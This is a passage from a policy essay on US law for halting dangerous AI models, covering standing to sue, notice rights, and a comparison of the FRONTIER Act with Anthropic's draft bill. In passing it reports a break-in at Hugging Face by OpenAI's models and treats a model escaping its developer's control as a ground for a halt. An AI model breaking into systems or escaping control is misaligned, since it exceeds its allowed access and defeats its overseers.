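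A month later, a judge in Chicago ruled against the Trump administration in a similar dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* describes a Facebook group and a phone app for sharing sightings and videos of immigration officers. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and hinting at prosecution. The claimants could show the connection that was missing in *Murthy*, partly because Attorney General Pam Bondi publicly announced that Facebook had removed the group after hearing from her department. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* forbids any action, "formal or informal", to make Facebook suppress the group. In August, Alonso refused to dismiss the case.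 But Facebook and Apple are not parties, so the order doesn't require them to restore anything.

Users of an AI model would find it even harder to prove such pressure. A Facebook user can at least see that her post is gone. But if an official persuaded a developer to train its model to avoid criticising the government, users would see only bland answers, which the developer could have many reasons to train for.

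### What a legislature can add

A legislature can make an injury easier to prove by requiring officials to notify the people affected. For example, a law could require an AI safety office that passed an employee's name to an immigration agency to tell her within 90 days, unless a judge agreed to a delay. The notice would give her written evidence of most of what the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had to guess.

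A person whose information was misused also needs a legal claim. Congress can create a right to sue the government and set minimum damages, as it did with $1,000 for unlawful disclosures of tax records. Without such a law, a person can seldom get money from the federal government, because no one can sue it for damages without its consent.

People with small individual losses may need an organisation to act for them. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people ask a non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf, and lets each EU country allow such bodies to act without being asked. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German consumer association could sue Facebook's owner under such a national rule without identifying any affected user.

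A determined complainant can achieve a lot even without Article 80. The campaigner Max Schrems brought his two best-known cases himself. In 2013, after the Snowden leaks, he complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could get it. The regulator rejected the complaint, partly because he had no evidence that the NSA had looked at his data. In 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the agreement that allowed such transfers, noting that a person's privacy can be interfered with even if they suffer no harm. In 2020 it struck down the replacement agreement.

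Schrems was less successful at representing others. More than 25,000 people had assigned him their claims against Facebook, but in 2018 the court refused to let him bring those claims in his home country as a consumer. His organisation, noyb, now uses Article 80, and filed 101 complaints within about a month of the 2020 ruling.

The United States responded to that ruling by creating a Data Protection Review Court in 2022. A European can complain to it about American surveillance without proving that any took place. A lawyer with access to the secret file, called a special advocate, argues the complainant's side. The complainant receives the same standard reply whether or not the court found a violation. This addresses Alito's worry about terrorists suing to learn whether they are targets. However, the attorney general appoints the judges, and Americans cannot use the court.

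Congress gave the FISA court a panel of outside lawyers in 2015, after the court had approved the phone records programme without hearing anyone argue against it. The lawyers can oppose the government's reading of the law in important cases, but they cannot appeal if they lose.

Finally, a statute can bar the government from using misused information in legal proceedings. This gives officials who want a conviction a reason to follow the rules, but it doesn't help someone they embarrass, dismiss or merely watch. Drafters also have to specify which proceedings the ban covers. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that unlawfully obtained evidence is usually admissible in deportation hearings, so a ban limited to criminal trials would not help an employee whose visa details had reached the immigration agency.

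### The constitutional limit on new rights to sue

Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), Congress cannot give everyone a right to sue in federal court. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared consumers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked thousands of people as possible matches because they shared a first and last name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. A federal statute gave each consumer a right to sue and to claim between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation.

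A jury awarded more than $60 million to 8,185 people. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to another business had standing to sue over the false label. The other 6,332 had the same label in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it in the period covered by the case. The majority compared this to writing a libellous letter and leaving it in a drawer. A claimant must have suffered a harm similar to one that courts have traditionally recognised, and a breach of the statute alone is not enough.

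Justice Thomas argued in dissent that courts had long let people sue over the violation of a private right without proving any further harm. He thought Congress could create such rights. His argument is especially strong for secret powers, because a legislature often wants to stop a misuse before anyone shares the file.

A right to sue over an AI safety file would therefore work best against disclosure. The Court has named the disclosure of private information and intrusion into someone's private affairs as traditional harms, so an employee could probably sue if the safety office sent her details to the immigration agency. She would have much more trouble if the office only kept them too long. Her chances would be somewhere in between if an agency secretly used them for a new purpose itself, and she could rely on *ACLU v. Clapper* only if the original collection was unlawful.

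The limit applies only to federal courts. California could let people sue state officials in its own courts for misusing an incident report, even if they had suffered no harm that a federal judge would recognise.

### Who could challenge an order to halt a model?

When officials halt a model for an improper reason, the developer has the clearest right to sue, but it may choose not to because it needs the government's goodwill for its next model and a settlement may restore its sales sooner. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation, but when the Commerce Department forced its models offline on 12 June 2026, it went to the department to negotiate. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, reported that a meeting was set for the following Monday. By then, more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding that the government reverse the order. The models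 were back within three weeks. Such a deal may suit both sides but leave a misuse unexamined.

Other people may suffer from the same order. Their chances in an American federal court vary a good deal.

| Person | Possible harm | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Loses a tool it pays for | Probably, if the loss is specific |
| Individual user | Loses access to the model | Probably after an open halt; very difficult if officials secretly influenced the answers |
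| Safety researcher | Cannot finish a study of the model | Possibly, with a particular project under way; a general interest in safety is not enough |
| Rival developer | Loses sales because officials spare a favoured competitor | Rarely, because courts seldom let one company demand enforcement against another |
| Person named in seized files | Another agency receives her details | Probably, if she finds out |

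Customers have had a stronger case for being allowed to sue since 2025, when the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied to carmakers. The producers could sue even though the rules didn't directly target them, because the rules would predictably reduce petrol sales. Legion LegalTech, the American firm with Canadian developers described in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), could use the same argument. The government might object that Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone, but the order's short deadline left Anthropic no realistic alternative.

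Standing does not guarantee a ruling, because courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, and Legion's was over within a week. Courts make an exception when officials might do the same thing again. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his case over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, which would help a customer argue for the same exception.

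Users in Europe would face a stricter rule if they challenged a European Commission order to take a model off the market. Since a 1963 case about a clementine importer, people who challenge a decision addressed to someone else must usually show that it singles them out almost as much as it does the addressee. Millions of users of one chatbot could not show that. The GDPR's collective complaints would not help either, because they concern personal data, not access to a product.

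### Wider standing in an emergency

Letting more people sue creates safety risks. If an official halts a model on a Friday because it is helping criminals break into hospitals' computers, 40 customers could sue in 20 cities by Monday. One judge who misunderstands the evidence could put the model back online. A competitor might join a case to learn about the model's weaknesses, and a customer might be acting for the criminals. The official would also spend the week writing statements for lawyers when she should be dealing with the hospitals.

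Fixed damages could deter a cautious official from ordering a halt, even a well-founded one. If 10 million Americans used the model and each could claim $1,000 for an unlawful halt, the government would risk a $10 billion bill.

Congress can reduce the first problem by sending every challenge to one court and setting deadlines. It did both in the 2024 law on TikTok. The company and a group of its users brought separate cases, which the court heard together, and the Supreme Court gave its final ruling a little over eight months after TikTok sued. That was fast for a constitutional case, but much longer than the 18 days that the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted. Courts can move faster, as in 1971, when the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after a judge first stopped the *New York Times* from publishing. Justice Harlan complained that the Court had been "almost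 irresponsibly feverish". Technical evidence about an AI model would be harder to absorb at that speed than a claim about secret documents.

The halt order should normally stay in force while the court considers it, because the deaths that a mistaken release may cause are worse than the money lost in a mistaken halt. To balance this, the law could require the government to ask a judge for permission to continue the halt beyond, say, 14 days. A judge would then review the order even if the developer was afraid to sue. The judge could appoint an advocate with access to the secret evidence to argue for users, so they would not need to hire their own lawyers. The government and the developer could still avoid this review by settling privately before the deadline.

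For that reason, customers also need a way to get a ruling after the emergency. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a claim for one dollar in damages can allow a case to continue after officials have abandoned the policy that caused the harm. Congress could let customers claim one dollar plus their legal costs from the government for an unlawful halt. A court could then decide whether the order had been legal even if officials had withdrawn it, and the award would be too small to deter officials from issuing justified orders or to attract speculative lawsuits. People whose private information officials had unlawfully disclosed could still receive a larger fixed sum, because there would be far fewer of them and paying them would not discourage officials from halting a dangerous model.

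## Two bills for halting a dangerous AI model, compared clause by clause

The two most detailed American proposals for halting a dangerous AI model differ mainly in when a judge becomes involved. Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model at once and defend the order later. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could act against the model.

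Neither bill is law. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, unless both Houses pass it first. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will then control both Houses and that their leaders want a bill on AI, though the White House may be unreceptive. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had their own draft by September, which would also let the government block unsafe models. Whoever writes the next bill will probably borrow from these texts, so the details matter even if both proposals fail.

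### How the FRONTIER Act would halt a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act deals with imminent catastrophic risks. An order under it can cover training, release and the developer's internal use. It can also be narrower than a full halt, for example by excluding certain users or applying only while a particular safeguard is missing. Unless the order provides otherwise, it extends to modified copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

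The bill text on Rep. Trahan's website sets out this procedure:

1. *Provisional order.* The Secretary makes a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, and he need not have finished a technical assessment. He must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the fault. He can skip that step if he explains in writing why the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days.
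2. *Hearing.* The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing within the department. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. *Final order.* The Secretary makes a full written finding, with its factual basis and his main reasons. A final order lasts 90 days.
4. *Renewal.* He can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, without any overall limit, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

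If the department has published test methods relevant to the finding, the Secretary must apply them and attach the results. This gives a careless or hostile Secretary a reason never to publish any.

The rules on lifting an order are stricter. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would end the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions, and must also lift any part that could be removed without leaving an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

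Congress would learn more than the public. Four congressional committees would receive every order within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with sensitive details removed. The public might therefore first learn of a provisional order from the notice lifting it. If the order lapsed instead, the Secretary would not have to publish anything.

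At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes this as the burden of justifying the order, but that burden may be lighter than it sounds. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending contractors, and there it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so he in effect judges his own order.

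Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on some constitutional claims. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. A developer that asks for a hearing on the tenth day may wait until the fortieth for a decision, and the Secretary then has five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. It could therefore take more than six weeks for a judge to look at the evidence.

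### What Anthropic's draft would require

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the possible harm would also have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

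The Commerce Department would petition a federal court and make its own case, separately from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the most disputed parts of the text.

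| Question | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to halt a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court |
| Does the model stay available meanwhile? | No | Yes, until the court orders otherwise |
| How much does the court defer? | It upholds a final order unless it is arbitrary or unlawful | Not at all |
| Which weapons count? | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Biological, according to Stanciuc; cyberattacks count separately |
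| Who checks the developer? | Evaluators licensed by the government, for the largest developers | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| How soon must evaluators report an imminent risk? | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

When the draft leaked, an Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. Within days, the company promised to rewrite part of the draft.

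### An emergency with incomplete evidence

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Saturday morning. On Friday evening, government testers find that the model gave novices effective help with a dangerous virus in two out of three trials. They have not had time to repeat the trials, and they estimate a 30% chance that the result is real. Waiting a few days is sensible because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them.

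The FRONTIER Act handles this well because the Secretary can issue a provisional order that evening, and the testers then have up to 45 days to check whether they were right.

Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would need a judge on Friday night. They could probably find one, because American courts hear urgent applications at short notice. But the judge would have to assess the trials herself, without deferring to the people who ran them. If she asked whether the result was more likely than not to be real, the government would lose. Its lawyers could answer that they only have to prove a risk, and that a 30% chance of a working recipe for a virus is a risk. She might accept that argument, but relying on it would be risky.

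Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the company wants courts to be able to act on dangerous AI models as quickly as they can on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that workplace law favours the government more than this comparison suggests, because a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. The order lasts at most five days, which might be long enough to repeat the virus trials. If Anthropic copied that procedure and set a lower standard of proof for the first five days, its draft would deal with this case almost as well as the FRONTIER Act does.

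### A halt that punishes a critic

Suppose the head of an AI company accuses the president of corruption. The next day, the Secretary of Commerce halts the company's main model because of a minor weakness that its rivals' models share.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who orders a model offline must describe the supposed danger in writing and send the order to Congress. His provisional order lapses after 45 days, and to keep the model offline longer he needs a final order, which a court can review. If he lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the bar on ordinary court review never lifts. He cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but by then a company that earned $40 million a day from the model would have lost $1.8 billion, as well as any customers who had moved to a competitor.

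The company's best chance is the exception for constitutional claims, but it preserves only challenges to section 8 itself and to the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill. A company punished for its speech would be claiming that section 8 is valid but this particular order is retaliation, and a government lawyer would argue that the exception doesn't cover that claim.

The company would probably win that argument. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a man whom the CIA had fired for being gay pursue his constitutional claims, even though the statute left firings to the director's discretion. The Court required a very clear statement from Congress before treating such claims as barred. But the company might spend most of the 45 days proving it could sue. Drafters could remove the doubt by extending the exception to "any order under" section 8.

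Anthropic's draft protects the critic much better. The model stays available while a judge examines the evidence, and a weakness that every rival shares is unlikely to persuade her. The Secretary could still file a poorly supported petition to scare the company's customers, but that is a much smaller punishment than a halt.

However, the company would remain exposed to other laws. Cimino said the draft "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". This seems to conflict with Stanciuc's report that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, an official who disliked a company could avoid the court by sending an export-control letter like the one the Commerce Department sent in June.

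### A halt traded for political answers

A subtler official might use a real fault as leverage. Suppose a model has a security weakness that arguably justifies a halt, and officials privately tell the developer that everything would go more smoothly if the model also stopped criticising the government's economic policy.

The FRONTIER Act protects against this well on paper. The order must name the repair that would end the danger, and that repair could not plausibly involve economic opinions. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has made the repair. But he also decides whether the repair is good enough, and a developer losing money every day may prefer not to argue. Section 8 does not forbid officials from asking for unrelated changes while an order is in force.

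Invented figures can illustrate the leverage each bill would give the official. If a developer sells $40 million a day, a provisional order that runs its full course costs it $1.8 billion. Under Anthropic's draft, the same official can only threaten to go to court. If he has a 10% chance of winning a 90-day halt, the expected cost to the developer is $360 million, a fifth as much, so it may well refuse his demands and let him go to court.

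If the weakness is serious, an official might have a 60% chance of winning, which would make the threat worth more than $2.1 billion. Anthropic's draft therefore protects a developer with a safe model better than one with a dangerous model. That makes sense for safety, but it doesn't protect people who read the dangerous model's answers, which might still change on economic policy. A private deal made before anyone files a petition would leave no court record either.

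### A danger on neither list

Suppose banks and pension funds use a frontier model to trade shares. One afternoon it sells a huge number of shares, copies of it at other firms do the same, and the market loses $500 billion in value. The model's users had told it to trade, and it has not broken into or stolen anything or escaped anyone's control.

The FRONTIER Act would not let the Secretary halt this model even if it were about to do the same thing again. The conduct fits none of the listed routes to a catastrophe, and the bill's definition of property excludes "the loss of value of equity". Without that exclusion, a disappointing product launch could count as a billion-dollar catastrophe. Anthropic's narrower list doesn't cover the crash either. If Stanciuc's summary is complete, the list also leaves out a model that helps someone make nerve gas.

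AI that does AI research is a more likely omission. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei's June proposals called for mandatory tests for four risks, including automated research. The draft does not list it as a ground for a halt, although Hashim credits the draft with handling the risk better than the FRONTIER Act in other ways. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could at least restrict a model that a company used only internally, but he would have to show that it might escape control or cause one of the other listed harms. That could be difficult while the research was going well.

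Officials would still have options in these cases. Exchanges can suspend trading, and the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause does not apply to dangers outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so officials could use other laws. But those laws were made for other purposes and have none of section 8's deadlines.

### Why draft narrowly?

The argument for a narrow power has three premises: powers outlast the people who create them, later holders may be hostile, and the text of a statute will restrain those holders. Each is partly true, and critics of Anthropic's draft address all three.

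The history supports the first premise, since nobody who voted for IEEPA in 1977 expected a president to use it for worldwide tariffs. But a narrow definition also stays in force after its drafters are gone. Hashim objects that Anthropic's draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override many state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argues that a law that overrides state laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

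This is a strong objection, and it applies in part to the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary could update the requirements for developers' safety plans and for evaluators, but not the list of catastrophic risks or the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Legislators who worry that a bad administration could inherit a broad power should also worry that an outdated list could still be in force when AI poses serious dangers.

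The critics mostly accept the second premise. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch", and Mowshowitz takes the potential for abuse seriously, especially the abuse of threats. They object to the priority Anthropic gives that risk. Mowshowitz argues that ordinary safety laws weigh harms against benefits, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. The victims of a released virus cannot recover as a company can after losing $1.8 billion to a spiteful order.

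That comparison is right for the worst cases, but it leaves out how often each kind of mistake would happen. No frontier model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe these bills describe, while the government has already acted against one developer in ways a federal judge found retaliatory. At least for the next few years, wrongful halts would probably be much more common than justified ones that prevented a disaster. Whether their frequency matters more than the size of the disaster depends on probabilities nobody knows well.

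Narrow drafting does not stop an official from ignoring a real danger. Under both bills, a Secretary who is friendly with a developer could do this, because neither bill obliges him to act when an evaluator reports an imminent risk. Adding conditions for a halt also makes it easier for him to explain why he did not order one.

Amodei replied to this in a post on 7 December. According to the full translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he argued that agencies with an arbitrary power to block models often become lax, because nothing forces them to follow a disciplined process. Agencies that must explain themselves to a court, he said, tend to be stricter and more rigorous, so a law that requires this may be stronger than it sounds.

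This may sometimes be true, but American asbestos regulation is a clear counterexample. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option, as the statute required. The agency did not ban another existing chemical under that provision until after Congress rewrote it in 2016. The prospect of going to court had made the agency more careful but also much less willing to act. Cimino himself cited chemical risks as a template for urgent court action, and he acknowledged that the bar for blocking an AI model must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

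### Does the text restrain a hostile official?

The third premise is the most doubtful. A court stopped the IEEPA tariffs because the statute didn't mention tariffs, but a different court read "otherwise manipulate" broadly enough to cover Anthropic's contract terms. Precise wording helps if a judge can apply it in time and officials have no easier statute to use. Each bill is weak on one of these points. The FRONTIER Act restricts officials' use of other laws but keeps judges out for six weeks. Anthropic's draft brings in a judge at the start but, on Cimino's account, leaves export controls available.

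A narrow statute can then restrain mainly the officials who least need restraining. A conscientious Secretary who finds a dangerous model would follow the statute, go to court and perhaps lose, while a hostile one would use export law instead. Mowshowitz makes a related point about June, when the government took Fable offline without any formal procedure and argued its case later. He would prefer a proper power to halt a model immediately, subject to a quick challenge in court.

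### Whom does the draft protect?

Hashim thinks the draft reads as though Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. The company did have interests to protect when it published its June proposals, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and was already in court against the Pentagon. But a self-interested company can still propose a good rule, and the critics' more useful objections are to particular clauses.

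Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, notes that the draft requires the court to consider the harm a halt would do, but not the harm the public might suffer without one. This is a flaw, though probably a smaller one than it seems. The government has to prove a catastrophic risk to get an order, so its lawyers would center their case on that harm, and judges deciding on injunctions normally consider the public interest on both sides. Adding one sentence would fix the clause. The words "without deference" would do more than this omission to block necessary halts, because few judges can tell a sound test of a model from a bad one.

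Calvin also argues that the draft could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. According to Hashim, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States have hardly used such powers, so the immediate loss would be small. But if the Commerce Department were unwilling to act against a favoured developer, a state might be the only government willing to do so.

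Charlie Bullock of LawAI is more worried about the evaluators. Without licences, he expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluator may be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so weak audits would undermine the power to halt a model even if the rest of the draft were perfect. A developer that chooses an undemanding evaluator might never face a petition, because the department would lack the information to write one. The FRONTIER Act lets the government revoke an evaluator's licence for missing a serious danger. This is the better design, although a hostile official could also use licensing to remove evaluators who gave good results to a company the official disliked.

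### Anthropic's promised revisions

Cimino called the wording on overriding state law imprecise and promised that the company would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its own model. He offered only to discuss the court procedure further. He thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California law.

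A lower threshold would make it easier for a Secretary to justify a halt. Mowshowitz cites the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a worked example for this debate. The break-in did far less than $1 billion of damage. A Secretary could argue that the same models might cause a much larger incident next time, but he would have to persuade a court of it. He would have far less to prove if the threshold were, say, $50 million.

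Amodei went further than Cimino in December, admitting that the clause overriding state law was too broad and that he had never read the draft, which he described as a quick attempt to turn part of the company's framework into legal language. He was not sure that Anthropic would write another bill, and thought an informal framework might be more useful to members of Congress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed five elements for legislation, including mandatory testing and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei now says that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. This answers much of the criticism about state law, but he still favours making the government justify a halt to a court.

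### Restricting what officials may ask for

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, has argued for rules that bind the government as well as the industry. Such rules could avoid part of the dispute because they need not make a real danger harder to stop. A statute could let the Secretary halt a model quickly while forbidding officials to base the start, terms or end of a halt on the model's political answers or the company's public statements. It could also require officials to record every request they make to the developer while the order is in force.

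These rules would not have delayed the order on Friday evening. They would have made the private demand about economic policy illegal, and the record would have given the developer evidence to show a judge. An official could still make such a demand by telephone and leave the call out of the record, so the rules would work best in departments with many career staff who might object. They would also need a court that could hear the complaint before the 45 days ran out.

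### A list that experts can extend

Legislators could deal with unlisted dangers by letting a panel of experts add to the list, subject to a veto by the legislature. For example, the panel might propose adding automated AI research and publish its evidence. The new category would take effect 30 days later unless legislators rejected it.

The veto is hard to design in the United States because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote of one House. Both Houses have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who can refuse to sign it. A president who wanted a broader power could therefore protect an addition that most of Congress opposed. Congress could avoid this by making each addition expire after a year or two unless Congress voted to keep it. Britain does not have this problem, because Parliament can require its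 own approval before a minister's regulations take effect.

American drug law works roughly like this. Makers of illegal drugs used to escape the list of banned substances by slightly changing a molecule, so Congress let officials add a dangerous new substance for two years, with a possible one-year extension. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. The temporary power let officials respond quickly to a danger that the original list had missed. It also led to a permanent and much broader ban, as a sceptic would have predicted, though Congress had to vote for that openly.

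Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary who advises him. If he chose the panel for an AI list in the same way, it might add whatever category he needed to act against a particular company. The list would need protection against this, so the statute could let several outside scientific bodies nominate panel members, and apply each new category only to orders issued after a fixed delay. An order to deal with an emergency that fitted no existing category would then have to wait until the delay had passed, unless Congress acted faster.
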